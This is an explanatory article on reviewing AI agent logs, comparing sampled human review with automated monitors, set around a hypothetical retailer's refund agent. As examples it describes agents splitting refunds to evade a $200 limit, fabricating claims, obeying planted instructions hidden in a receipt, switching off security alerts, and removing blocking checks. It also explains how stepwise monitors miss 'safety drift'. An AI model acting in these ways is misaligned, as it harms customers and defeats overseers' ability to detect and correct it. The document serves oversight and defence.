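# Human Log Review and Automated Monitoring of AI Agents

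## Agent logs and the two ways of watching them

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment interface. As it works, the software around it keeps a log of the instructions the agent received, the tools it used and the results those tools returned. Companies that deploy agents have two main ways to search these logs for work that went wrong. Staff can read a sample at fixed intervals, or software can scan the logs and alert someone when it finds something suspicious.

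A hypothetical online retailer of household appliances uses an agent to handle 5,000 customer tasks a day, mostly refunds, delivery changes and warranty claims. Each attempt at a task, from instruction to finish, is called a run. On an ordinary Monday, the agent refunds the wrong order in some runs, promises replacements the warehouse doesn't stock in others, and in one run emails a customer's home address to a stranger. The retailer needs a way to find out about these errors.

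Complaints would reveal only some of these errors, because a customer who received two refunds has little reason to report it, and one whose address went to the wrong recipient may never find out. The retailer also can't read every transcript. At five minutes per run, one day's transcripts would take one reader more than fifty working days.

Many real companies would also struggle with the question. *AlphaEval* (2026), a study of how to test agents under working conditions, surveyed 27 companies that build AI products. About a quarter had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product, 63% had low confidence that a model update improved it, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. The survey is small, but a larger one, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), also found little formal measurement. Of the 86 deployed systems it covered, 74% depended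 mainly on human evaluation. That figure concerns how teams judge an agent's quality, which is broader than reading its logs every day. Many of those systems also had a safeguard that the retailer lacks, because someone besides the customer saw the agent's output. Just over half served the company's own employees, and even in customer-facing systems an expert typically checked the output. The retailer's agent deals only with the public, so no employee sees its work unless someone chooses to check it.

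### What a log contains

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The retailer's software sends the model her message, a list of available tools and a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that sets out the refund policy and forbids refunds above $200 without approval. The model writes its reasoning and then a tool call (a structured request), in this case to look up the order. The software executes the call and returns the result. The model reasons again and requests a $45 refund through the payment tool. The loop continues until the model writes a closing message to the customer. The transcript is the ordered record of the whole run, in a form that a person or another model can read.

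*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several other bodies, uses "log" to mean any record generated by the use of an AI system. The first layer of a log is the prompts, which show what the customer wanted and what the retailer forbade. Without them, a reader cannot tell a wrong refund from a permitted one. The next layer is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. It may explain why the agent picked the wrong order, though it can also be incomplete or misleading.

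Tool calls show what the agent did, and tool outputs show what information it got back. A reader needs both, because a call to a payment tool can look normal even if the tool returned an error and the agent then told the customer that her money was on its way. Outputs can also give the agent information that nobody meant it to have. Dubois and colleagues describe this happening in AgentHarm, a set of tests for harmful behaviour by agents, where error messages contained a file path that revealed the test to the model. Researchers noticed this only later.

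Metadata covers times, costs, error codes and the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). It is dull to read but easy to search. A simple query finds the refund that took four seconds and the one that took forty minutes, both of which deserve a second look, before anyone opens a transcript.

The remaining layer comes from systems outside the agent, such as the payment provider's ledger, the mail server's list of sent messages, network traffic and the operating system's record of files and programs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes several ways of collecting it. Some designs place a gateway between the agent and its tools and log what passes through. Another, AgentSight, attaches probes to the operating system that can capture both the agent's exchanges with the model and their effects on the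 machine. These records are useful when the agent's own account is wrong, such as when it promises a refund in its closing message but the payment ledger doesn't contain one. However, they lack context. A network record may show that a program sent data to some address at 10:05, but an engineer must still work out which run and which customer the data belonged to.

Wang and colleagues found that only a few logging methods combine outside records with the agent's own. They also found that most methods retain inputs, results and metadata, while fewer retain reasoning or permissions. Without permissions, the retailer's log might include the details of a $450 refund but not whether a supervisor had approved it.

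### What a company that rents its model may never receive

Most deployers do not run the model themselves. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed models, which the developer typically runs on its own servers and sells access to. The retailer's software sends the prompts and executes the tool calls, so it can log those layers in full. It may not be able to do the same for the chain of thought, because the model produces it on the developer's servers.

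According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A deployer can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. By default, the newer Claude models return an empty field instead of a summary, along with an encrypted copy of the reasoning that the deployer passes back unread so that the model can continue its work. OpenAI's GPT models work similarly. The deployer can see how many tokens the model spent on reasoning and receives a summary only on request. Deployers can't rely on asking the model to write out its reasoning in the reply, because Anthropic warns that several of its recent models may refuse.

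Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do not have this limit. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that host its open-weight gpt-oss models can pass on the raw text, which OpenAI does not provide for the models it hosts itself.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. If that is right, the developer of a rented model can monitor its own agents more effectively than its customers can monitor theirs, because customers don't see the original reasoning. Summaries probably make up part of the difference. Anthropic maintains that they preserve the key ideas, but a deployer can't check them against the original. The retailer should at least turn summaries on before the agent starts work, because by default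 its logs will have blanks in place of the reasoning.

Some researchers try to reconstruct missing reasoning afterwards. Watson, one of the tools in the survey by Wang and colleagues, infers an agent's likely reasoning from its visible inputs and outputs. This may help an investigator form a hypothesis, but the inference should not count as a record of what the model wrote. A company that rents a complete agent from a vendor, rather than just the model, may be even worse off, because it also depends on the vendor for records of the tool calls.

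### Two methods and three choices

In sampled review, people read a chosen fraction of transcripts at fixed intervals. At the retailer, two employees might follow a written procedure to read 100 of the previous day's runs each morning.

In automated monitoring, software called a monitor examines the logs, either during a run or after it, and flags some of them. A flag that the monitor sends to a person for a decision is an alert. The simplest monitors apply fixed rules, such as flagging every refund above $200. An automated reviewer is a monitor in which a language model reads the transcript and judges it against written criteria. Dubois and colleagues used both methods to look for runs in which agents had refused to attempt cybersecurity exercises. They first searched for the terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found a few cases. But models refused in varied language, and some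 clear refusals contained no obvious keyword, so the researchers had a language model classify whole transcripts instead.

A company makes three separate decisions about monitoring its agents: whether a person or software reads the logs, whether they read a sample or every run, and whether they read during the run or afterwards. Software can therefore read a sample the next day, and people can read runs live. The choice of reader affects which problems are recognised and how much each transcript costs to read. Coverage determines whether anyone or anything reads a rare bad run. Timing determines whether the retailer can stop a refund or can only ask for the money back.

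A company that treats these decisions as one may draw the wrong lesson from a failure. If the morning review misses the email that revealed a customer's address, the two reviewers may still be excellent at their job. The transcript may not have been among the 100 they read, in which case software reading the same 100 would have missed it too.

Real systems mix these choices. In OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents, software reads the transcripts and people examine the alerts. According to OpenAI figures reported by the technology news site IT Brief Australia, the system monitored tens of millions of runs over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts that went to human reviewers. Many of those came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. The monitor worked after the fact, but shorter delays could eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

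People can also work live. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Under the retailer's approval rule, a supervisor looks at each refund above $200 before the payment goes out. Software can also read a sample. If an automated reviewer is too expensive to run on all 5,000 transcripts, the retailer might give it one in ten and leave the rest to cheap rules. Software can also choose which transcripts people read, such as those from runs with tool errors or successful runs that took suspiciously few steps. When there are few runs, such as thirty a day in the first week of a trial, one employee could read every transcript.

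### How to describe what a method catches

To compare such arrangements, the retailer has to count both the problem runs each method misses and the sound runs it flags by mistake. The table gives invented figures for one day of automated monitoring.

| | Run contains a problem | Run is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags it | 40 (true flags) | 160 (false flags) | 200 |
| Monitor does not flag it | 10 (missed) | 4,790 | 4,800 |
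| Total | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |

The base rate is the share of all runs that contain the problem being looked for, here 50 in 5,000, or 1%. It varies by problem, since careless wording may turn up every hour and a leaked address once a year. Recall is the share of problem runs that the monitor flags, here 40 out of 50. Precision is the share of flagged runs that contain the problem, here 40 out of 200, so reviewers who check every alert will find nothing wrong in four out of five flagged runs.

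The false-alarm rate is the share of problem-free runs that the monitor flags. Here it is 160 out of 4,950, or about 3%. People easily confuse it with precision because both involve false flags. Even at 3%, false flags fill most of the alert queue, because problem-free runs outnumber problem runs by 99 to 1.

The retailer sees only the 200 alerts, not this table, and someone has to read them to learn which are true. Finding the ten missed runs among the other 4,800 requires reading transcripts that the monitor did not flag, so Dubois and colleagues advise sampling those as well. The table also depends on someone being able to say which runs contain a problem. One careful reader can tell whether a refund went to the wrong order, but raters will often disagree about whether the agent was rude, so Dubois and colleagues recommend using several for judgements of that kind.

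The same terms apply to human reviewers, but a reviewer may catch every problem in the transcripts she opens and still have low recall over the whole day, because most of the problem runs are in transcripts that nobody opened. Anyone who quotes a recall figure for sampled review should therefore say whether it covers only the opened transcripts or all of them.

Detection delay is the time between an event and the moment a responsible person learns of it. Suppose the agent emails the customer's address to a stranger at 10:05 a.m. on Monday and the monitor raises an alert one minute later. If the employee who handles alerts doesn't open the queue until 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the delay is almost 23 hours. Under the morning review, the retailer would learn of the email at about the same time if the transcript was among the 100. Otherwise, it would have to wait for the customer to complain.

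## What to look for in the logs

The employees who read the retailer's transcripts each morning need to be told what counts as a problem, and any monitor needs written criteria or rules. A useful starting point is the anomaly, an event or pattern in the logs that is unusual or that the company does not permit. Some anomalies are harmless, and harm can also occur in runs where nothing unusual happens.

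### Unusual and harmful

Suppose a customer writes to the retailer in Welsh about a broken dishwasher. The agent calls a translation tool for the first time that year, uses ten times the usual number of tokens and pays the correct refund. This run is unusual but harmless. Now suppose the retailer extends its returns period from 14 to 30 days, but nobody updates the system prompt. Every day the agent refuses forty customers who are entitled to refunds. These harmful runs look just like the correct refusals of the month before.

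Software that looks for unusual behaviour would flag the Welsh customer and miss the forty refusals. Some detectors learn what is normal from past logs. *DriftNet* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks against agents, mentions one called TraceAegis, which extracts patterns of behaviour from normal runs. If the retailer trained such a detector on logs that already contained the wrong refusals, the detector would probably treat them as normal. To recognise the refusals as wrong, a reader or monitor has to compare them with the current returns policy.

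A large number of flags is therefore weak evidence of harm. Codenotary, which sells monitoring software, claims that its product watches more than three million agent interactions a day and flags about 7% of them, as Techzine reported. The flags cover everything from exposed passwords to excessive token use. If the same share of the retailer's runs drew a flag, its staff would have 350 to check every day. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a documentation page for a service that watches customers' agents, says that a flagged agent's actions need review, but that the flag doesn't establish that the agent went against its instructions.

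### A catalogue in seven groups

The table lists anomalies the retailer could look for. In the last column, "rule" means software can find the anomaly with a count, a comparison or a fixed list. "Reading" means a person or an automated reviewer has to understand the text.

| Group | Anomaly | Where it shows in the log | Harmless event that looks the same | Rule or reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource use | The agent repeats a failing tool call, or its cost jumps | Tool calls, error codes, times, token counts | The courier's tracking service is slow and the agent tries again | Rule |
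| Resource use | The agent completes a complex task in very few steps | Step count, list of tools used | The customer withdrew the claim | Rule to find it, reading to judge it |
| Access and scope | The agent contacts a new web domain or uses a new credential (a password or access key) | Network records, tool arguments, account names | The courier moved its tracking pages to a new address | Rule |
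| Access and scope | A tool refuses an action and the agent achieves it by another route | The refusal and the tool calls that follow it | The agent asks a supervisor, who approves the action | Reading |
| Effects on the outside world | The agent sends a message, submits a form or deletes a file that the task did not call for | Mail server, payment ledger, file records | The agent deletes a duplicate draft that it had just created | Rule to list the effects, reading to judge them |
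| Honesty about the work | The agent claims a test or check that it did not run, or its final report contradicts its tool calls | Closing message, tool calls, tool outputs | Other software ran the check before the agent started | Mostly reading |
| Planted instructions | Text in an email, attachment or web page directs the agent, and the agent obeys | Tool outputs and the next tool calls | A customer asks the agent to ignore her previous message | Reading |
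| Missing records | A payment has no transcript, or a field is empty | Run numbers, payment ledger, empty fields | A privacy setting left the field blank | Rule |
| Shifts across many runs | Refunds, refusals or complaints rise or fall | Daily totals by product, task and model version | A factory shipped a faulty batch of kettles | Rule to notice the change, reading to explain it |

*UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, divides failures in a similar way. Its classifier relies mainly on explicit signals in the log to identify timeouts, exceeded step limits and overflows of the model's context (the text it can take in at once). It examines the transcript to find reasoning errors and invalid tool calls.

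Rules are especially good at finding standard error codes. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a collection of agent transcripts with their errors marked, lists the most common ones. Codes 401 and 403 mean that a service rejected the agent's credentials or permissions, 404 that something doesn't exist, 429 that the agent sent too many requests, and 500 that the service itself failed. But *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems of several agents, found that failed runs often finish without a hard error signal. At the retailer, for example, the payment tool processes a refund for the wrong order exactly as it does a correct one.

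### Signals that are hard to interpret

Repeated steps are easy to count, but they aren't proof of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that carry out investigations, found repetition in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed runs with one model, Google's Gemini-3-Flash. Dubois and colleagues, in their guide to log analysis, list a narrower sign, repeated failure without a change of strategy. The retailer could flag an agent that sends the same call with the same arguments five times and gets the same error each time.

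Cost can mislead too, because difficult tasks take longer even when the agent handles them well. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 runs, in which the familiar link between long runs and failure reversed once they controlled for task difficulty. The retailer should therefore compare the cost of a warranty dispute with that of other warranty disputes, not with that of a delivery change.

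Reviewers need to check successful runs as well as failed ones. A warranty claim normally requires an order lookup, a purchase date and a photograph of the fault, so an agent that approves one after a single step has probably skipped something. Longer successful runs can be just as doubtful. *Failure as a Process* describes earlier work that found many "Lucky Passes", in which coding agents reached a correct result through brittle trial and error. *AgentAtlas* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents beyond their final answers, warns that an agent may reach a correct state by an unsafe path.

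When a tool refuses a request, the agent's next action can be hard to judge. Suppose the payment tool rejects a $450 refund because it exceeds the $200 limit. The agent could ask a supervisor, as the policy requires, or it could issue three refunds of $150. A rule that checks each payment separately would allow all three, so someone would have to think of adding a rule that totals the refunds for each order. *StepGuard* (2026) gives broader criteria for an automated reviewer. An action is unsafe if it follows harmful or planted instructions, relies on untrusted information, exceeds the authorised scope or materially advances a harmful plan. Using a sensitive tool isn't unsafe by itself. By these criteria, the three refunds are unsafe because they exceed the agent's authority, even though issuing refunds is part of its job.

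Honesty checks compare the agent's claims with its tool calls and their outputs. Suppose the agent tells a customer that it has checked the warehouse and a replacement kettle is in stock. If the transcript contains no call to the warehouse system, the agent made the claim up. If it made the call and the system returned zero kettles, the agent may have misread the result. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a study of why agents fail, puts these errors in separate categories. They need different fixes, since a clearer stock report might prevent a misreading but wouldn't help if the agent never checked the stock.

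Software can check some claims directly. In an example from Barke and colleagues, an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. Their software counted the options in the tool's output and found that the claim was wrong. It is much harder to check this way whether a photograph shows misuse rather than a manufacturing fault, because someone has to look at the photograph.

Planted instructions (prompt injection) are text that an outsider places where an agent will read it. A customer might attach a receipt with a line in white type telling the agent to refund the full order. A search for stock phrases will find crude attempts, but an attacker can word the instruction in many other ways. In long runs, the agent may read the text early and act on it much later. The retailer should record whether the agent followed the instruction or resisted it. *DriftNet* criticises another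 set of labels, AgentDoG, for marking a run only as safe when the agent resisted. That label is correct for the agent's behaviour, but it leaves out that someone is attacking the retailer.

Records are often missing for ordinary reasons. OpenAI's monitoring service can return an alert with no reason attached, for instance when the customer has an arrangement under which OpenAI retains no data. OpenAI also warns that its alerts aren't a complete audit history. A field that is blank in every run therefore suggests a setting, but one that is blank in only one run out of 5,000 is worth investigating. Records can also disappear because of something the agent did. In a post on how it measures alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), OpenAI describes an agent that switched off security alerts. A user had told it not to send Slack messages, and it took this to cover monitoring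 notifications. After such an event, an empty alert queue would look the same as a day with no problems. The retailer can guard against this by sending a test alert every morning and by matching each payment in the ledger to a transcript.

Someone who reads transcripts one at a time cannot see shifts across many runs. Suppose the agent accepts claims for cracked kettles without a photograph, and customers mention this online. Claims rise from 30 a day to 90, and many of the new ones are false. Each transcript shows a polite customer, a plausible complaint and a refund within the limit. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous systems, points to research on this kind of feedback, in which a deployed system's predictions change the data it later receives. It also notes that accidents can arise when parts that each work as designed interact.

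A change of model can also shift the mix of errors. *MAESTRO* found that different models fail in characteristic ways, so an update could replace one common error with another while the total stays the same. The retailer should break down its daily totals by error type and model version, or it may miss the change.

### A run in which every step is permitted

On the invented Monday described earlier, the agent emailed a customer's home address to a stranger at 10:05. It could have done this without breaking any of the retailer's rules. The table shows an invented log of a run where that happens, with the rule that allows each step.

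| Line | Time | Event in the log | Why the retailer permits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:01 | A message arrives from an unfamiliar email address. The sender gives an order number and a surname and asks when the kettle will arrive. | Anyone may contact the agent. |
| 2 | 10:01 | The agent looks up the order. The tool returns the delivery date, home address, phone number and contact email. | The agent may open any order that a message identifies. |
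| 3 | 10:02 | The agent replies with the delivery date. | An order number and surname are enough for delivery questions. |
| 4 | 10:03 | The sender writes that she has lost access to her old email account and asks the agent to use the new address. | Customers may change their contact details. |
| 5 | 10:03 | The agent replaces the contact email on the order. | An order number and surname are enough for this change. |
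| 6 | 10:03 | The agent sends a confirmation to the contact email on the order. | Every change requires a confirmation. |
| 7 | 10:04 | The sender asks for a copy of the invoice. | Customers may request invoices. |
| 8 | 10:04 | The agent compares the sender's address with the contact email on the order and finds a match. | The policy requires this check before the agent sends an invoice. |
| 9 | 10:05 | The agent emails the invoice, which includes the home address. | Invoices may go to the contact email on the order. |
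| 10 | 10:05 | The agent marks the task as resolved. | The sender has what she asked for. |

The problem begins at line 5, where the agent changes the contact email after receiving only an order number and a surname, both of which anyone could copy from a parcel label. The confirmation at line 6 goes to the new address, so the real customer hears nothing. By line 8 the security check is worthless, because it compares the sender's address with the one the requester supplied a minute earlier. The invoice at line 9 then gives the requester the customer's home address.

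*SafetyDrift* (2026), a paper on predicting unsafe behaviour by agents, defines this kind of run formally. Let a₁, …, a_T be the actions in a run of T steps. Safety drift occurs when safe(aₜ | contextₜ) is true at every step t, meaning each action looks safe in its immediate context, but the whole run violates a safety property. At the retailer, the property is that a customer's address goes only to that customer. A monitor that judges each action separately can't detect the violation. In the paper's two-step example, an agent reads an internal document that contains credentials and then sends an email.

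A reviewer who reads all ten lines can see the risk but can't tell whether the sender was a stranger, because a real customer who had lost her email account would leave the same log. The reviewer would have to call the phone number on the order to find out. The retailer could write a rule that flags any future run in which the agent changes the contact email and then sends personal details to the new address. It should also change the policy, since the agent followed it exactly.

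### What researchers found by reading failed runs

The catalogue above starts from what a company might worry about. Several research groups have instead started from transcripts and sorted the failures they found into types. An influential example is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). It is based on systems in which several agents work together. Six experts read 150 transcripts using grounded theory, a method in which readers start without fixed categories, describe what they see and gradually group their descriptions. They identified 14 types of failure in three groups: faulty system design, poor coordination between agents and weak checking of the result.

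The researchers then used a language model to apply these labels to a larger set of 1,642 transcripts. Step repetition made up 15.7% of the failures, and actions that didn't match the agent's stated reasoning made up 13.2%. The first figure needs care because *Think Locally, Explain Globally* often found repetition in successful runs too. The models were older than the ones companies use now, so the proportions may have changed.

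Barke and colleagues studied a setting much closer to the retailer's. They examined 170 failed runs, including 39 from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles returns, exchanges and address changes for simulated customers. Three annotators read the transcripts step by step and wrote a short description of every failure. They then marked the critical failure in each run, the earliest one from which the agent never recovered. Once new transcripts showed no new kinds of failure, the researchers settled on nine categories and tested them on 45 runs from other collections.

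Marking the critical failure keeps a reader from blaming an error that did no lasting damage. One run in an earlier dataset was labeled with a failure that the agent overcame by switching to another tool. Barke and colleagues instead marked a later step, where the agent made up a file path and never recovered. The marking took their annotators an average of 20 minutes per retail transcript, four times the five minutes assumed earlier for the retailer's daily reading.

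In the retail runs, a third of the critical failures occurred because the agent lacked information it needed from the customer. Misread tool outputs and failures to follow instructions or the plan each accounted for about a fifth. Only one of the 39 runs failed because the agent invented information. The sample is small and the agent used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but the result suggests that the retailer's reviewers should check whether the agent asked for missing details before it acted. In Magentic-One, a system that browses the web and works with files, safety policies or access restrictions caused a fifth of the critical failures, compared with none in the retail runs.

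The way researchers set up their agents also affects which errors they find. In *TRAIL*, four annotators with software engineering experience marked 841 errors in 148 transcripts, nearly six per transcript. About 42% were badly formatted outputs or failures to follow instructions. However, Deshpande and colleagues had given their coding agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors. An agent without those constraints would have had fewer instructions to break.

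*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) criticises *TRAIL* for having separate labels for "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance", whose definitions overlap so much that annotators had to choose between them arbitrarily. Barke and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by attaching yes-or-no questions to each category. For example, they ask whether the agent's plan was correct, to distinguish an agent that misunderstood the customer from one that understood her but departed from the plan.

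Most of this work starts from failed runs, so it can't show how often the same errors occur in successful ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers both. Its taxonomy comes from 3,211 failed debates, in which several agents discussed a question over multiple rounds. A language model did most of the sorting, and people checked it on 200 transcripts. The researchers found at least one error in 91.2% of the 500 successful debates they examined.

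Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates. The largest difference was in what the researchers call persistent wrong framing, where the agents kept to a mistaken view of the question. This occurred in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. The debates covered subjects such as medical questions and coding, so the percentages won't apply to a shop. But a reviewer who finds a mistake early in a transcript should read on to see whether the agent corrected it before it reached the customer.

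These lists describe broadly the same mistakes under different names, so the retailer gains little by searching for the best one. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of 27 papers, collected more than sixty named categories of error and merged them into six clusters. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has ten types in three groups, which cover reasoning, the order and ending of steps, and the execution of actions.

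A more serious limitation is that MAST, *AgentRx* and *TRAIL* mainly explain why an agent failed at its task. The agent that emailed the invoice completed its task, so a collection of failed runs would probably have left it out. OpenAI's tests for its GPT-6.2 models fill part of this gap by covering agents that get around restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, expose sensitive data, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. The company's audits have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated replacement records without telling the user.

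### Building a local catalogue

A published list of failures is a good first draft, but each company has failures of its own. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an early list that omitted the most common failures in the project's own transcripts, even though public taxonomies covered related categories. The third version came from reading those transcripts. The paper acknowledges that no controlled study shows that this procedure improves an agent. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that failures within one fixed system are often limited in number and tend to recur, which gives some reason to expect the procedure to be manageable.

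The retailer could begin with about 50 transcripts, including some successful ones, and keep reading until it stops finding new kinds of problem, as Barke and colleagues did. Two employees would describe each problem in a sentence before looking at any published list, then group their descriptions and write a yes-or-no question for each group. Dubois and colleagues suggest giving automated reviewers an "other" category for cases that fit nowhere else, and human readers can use one too. If more cases start landing in "other" after the retailer changes its model or adds a tool, the employees need to revise their categories.

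## How a sampled daily review is run

Businesses that handle payment cards have had to review logs every day since 2004. Their experience is useful to a company that wants its staff to read AI agent transcripts each morning.

### A precedent from payment cards

Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2004) required merchants that stored, processed or transmitted card data to review the logs of all system components at least daily. These logs record events such as logins and changes to files, so a reviewer looks for repeated wrong passwords rather than an incorrect refund.

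Companies disagreed about what "daily" meant, and some read it as every business day. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Effective Daily Log Monitoring* (2016) set the limit at 24 hours or one calendar day and said software could do the reviewing. The Council acknowledged that many organisations, even some with mature security, still struggled to keep up. It also noted that companies often overlooked the need to investigate what the review found.

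Later versions narrowed the daily rule and added automation. The current version, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), requires companies to review security events every day, along with the logs of systems that handle card data, other critical systems and security systems such as firewalls. Companies set their own intervals for reviewing the logs of other systems. Clause 10.4.1.1 also requires automated help with the review, which was only a recommendation until 31 March 2025. The Council added this requirement because manual review is difficult even for one or two systems, given how much data they generate.

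The standard requires companies to review all security events, so it isn't a precedent for sampling. If the retailer's agent handles card data, reading 50 transcripts a day won't be enough to comply. The retailer can still copy the standard's daily timetable and its duty to follow up.

### Drawing the day's sample

If each transcript takes five minutes, the retailer's two readers could get through 100 between them in a long morning. They should start with 50, because they also have to fill in forms, follow up on what they find and read some transcripts twice.

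The first job each morning is to list every run that started the previous day, including those that failed, timed out or were still open at 8 a.m. The retailer should keep incomplete runs in the list because an agent that crashed halfway through a warranty claim may already have paid the refund. Dubois and colleagues removed such runs from their own data, which is reasonable for researchers comparing models on finished exercises.

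A short script then numbers the runs and draws 30 at random, using the date as the seed (the number from which a computer generates a random sequence). It saves the seed, the list and the draw, so anyone can repeat the draw later and get the same 30 runs. Because the date fixes the seed, the readers can't keep drawing until they get an easy batch.

The other 20 places go to runs that are more likely to contain a problem, or in which a problem would do more damage. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading more of any category that is rare but important, such as mental health crises that make up only 5% of a chatbot's conversations. They also suggest choosing transcripts of different lengths, because patterns may differ between short and long ones. Their list also includes runs with tool errors, runs that succeeded suspiciously quickly, and runs that came close to a limit on steps or messages,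 which can be a sign of faulty tools or a badly designed task. The retailer might divide its sample as follows.

| Group | Places |
|---|---|
| Random draw from all runs | 30 |
| Refunds above $200, or several refunds on one order | 5 |
| A tool error or refusal, followed by a payment, message or deletion | 4 |
| Runs that reached or nearly reached the step limit | 3 |
| Approved claims with unusually few steps | 3 |
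| The longest transcripts of the day | 3 |
| A change of contact details, followed by an email with personal information | 2 |

The script again draws at random within each group, except for the longest transcripts, and gives any unused places to the random draw. It then shuffles all 50 and hides each transcript's group from the readers. Dubois and colleagues advise that people who label transcripts should not know what result the researcher expects. A reader who knows a transcript comes from the tool-error group will expect to find something wrong.

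The retailer has to keep separate totals for the random draw and the other groups, because only the random draw can be used to estimate the error rate across all 5,000 runs. Suppose the readers find a problem in one of the 30 random transcripts and in six of the other 20. The combined rate is seven in 50, or 14%, but it isn't a valid estimate for all the runs because the retailer chose 20 of those transcripts specifically to look for problems. Even the random draw, at 30 transcripts, is too small to reveal much about rare problems on a single day.

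There is little evidence on how large the sample should be. *How to set up manual review workflows for AI agent traces* (2026), a guide by Braintrust, which sells review software, recommends reviewing every high-stakes run plus a random sample of 1 to 5% of traffic. At the retailer, that sample would be 50 to 250 transcripts a day. The guide doesn't explain where those figures come from. In *How to Track What Your AI Agent Is Doing*, Michael O describes reading 10 to 15 random outputs a week in about 20 minutes, and claims that this has caught more problems than all his automated checks combined. His account covers only his own small business, where much of what the agent writes is social media posts, which take less time to check than refunds.

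### Reading a transcript

The retailer's readers should start with the task, then look at the agent's outward actions, meaning anything it did that affected a customer or another system. Next, they should look at any errors and what the agent did after them. They should read the closing message last, when they can compare it with the tool calls. Someone who reads a transcript from top to bottom may see the agent's explanation of an action before the action itself, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong payment look reasonable.

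Suppose a customer bought two kettles at $45 each, one arrived cracked, and she wants a refund for it. The reader writes down the task as "refund one kettle, $45". The reader then checks the payment ledger and the list of sent emails, which show two refunds of $45, one more than the task called for, and one message to the customer. She then looks at the errors and finds that the payment tool timed out after the first request and that the agent sent the request again without checking whether the first had gone through. In its closing message, the agent tells the customer that it has refunded $45.

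A reviewer who started with the closing message could easily have approved this run, because the message matches the request. At this point, the reviewer can use the agent's reasoning or the summary the retailer receives to find out why the agent tried again, but not to determine how much money left the account.

Readers don't have to read every transcript in full. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading only the start and end of some, to cover more transcripts, or about five turns either side of an event of interest. The second method works well for a long transcript that the script selected because of a tool error. Readers should still read the 30 random transcripts in full, because nobody knows in advance where a problem might be.

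A reviewer who reads only part of a transcript can also miss the cause of a problem. In the run where the agent emailed an invoice to someone who may have been a stranger, the problem began when the agent changed the contact email. In a longer conversation, that step could be thirty turns before the invoice. A reviewer who read only the five turns before the invoice would see the agent compare two matching addresses and send a document it was allowed to send.

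### Recording and escalating what readers find

For record-keeping, the payment-card guide *Complete PCI DSS Log Review Procedures* (Chuvakin, 2010) recommends a logbook to prove that a company reviews its logs and follows up. For each investigation, staff record the systems involved, the people they interviewed, what they did and why, and the outcome. The retailer's readers can't write that much about each of 50 transcripts, so they need a shorter form and can save the full logbook for serious cases. Here is the short form for the double refund.

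| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run number | 3117 |
| Reader, and times of opening and finishing | Reader A, 9:12 to 9:19 |
| Task | Refund one cracked kettle, $45 |
| Outward actions | Two refunds of $45; one email to the customer |
| What went wrong, in the reader's own words | The payment tool timed out. The agent sent the refund again without checking whether the first one had gone through. |
| Line where it began | 9 |
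| Severity | 2 |
| Whom the reader told, and when | Payments manager, 9:25 |
| Category | (blank until the weekly meeting) |

The reader fills in the outward actions even when she finds nothing wrong. This takes a minute and is some evidence that she checked the ledger. The line number is there because, as Braintrust points out, an engineer can't tell from a verdict on a whole run which step to fix.

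The Council's guidance on the current standard advises companies to decide in advance how to rank anomalies, how staff should report them and who will investigate. The retailer could rank anomalies in four grades.

| Severity | Meaning | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Harm is continuing or could spread | The agent sends a customer's address to someone else | Phone the duty manager within 15 minutes |
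| 2 | A customer or the retailer has lost something | The agent pays a refund twice or refuses a valid claim | Tell the responsible manager within four hours |
| 1 | Poor work without lasting damage | The agent asks for the order number three times | Raise it at the weekly meeting |
| 0 | No problem | An unusual request that the agent handled correctly | None |

The times are a starting point, and the retailer should change them if managers can't meet them. For grades 1 and 2, the reader should check the context before she reports anything. In an example from the Council's 2016 guidance, a database administrator's login to a server is routine unless the same person entered five wrong passwords just before it. For grade 3, the reader should stop reading and phone the duty manager without waiting to be certain, and the duty manager needs the authority to switch off the agent's email or payment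 tool. A false alarm might slow service for an hour, but a real leak could reach more customers while the reader finishes her batch.

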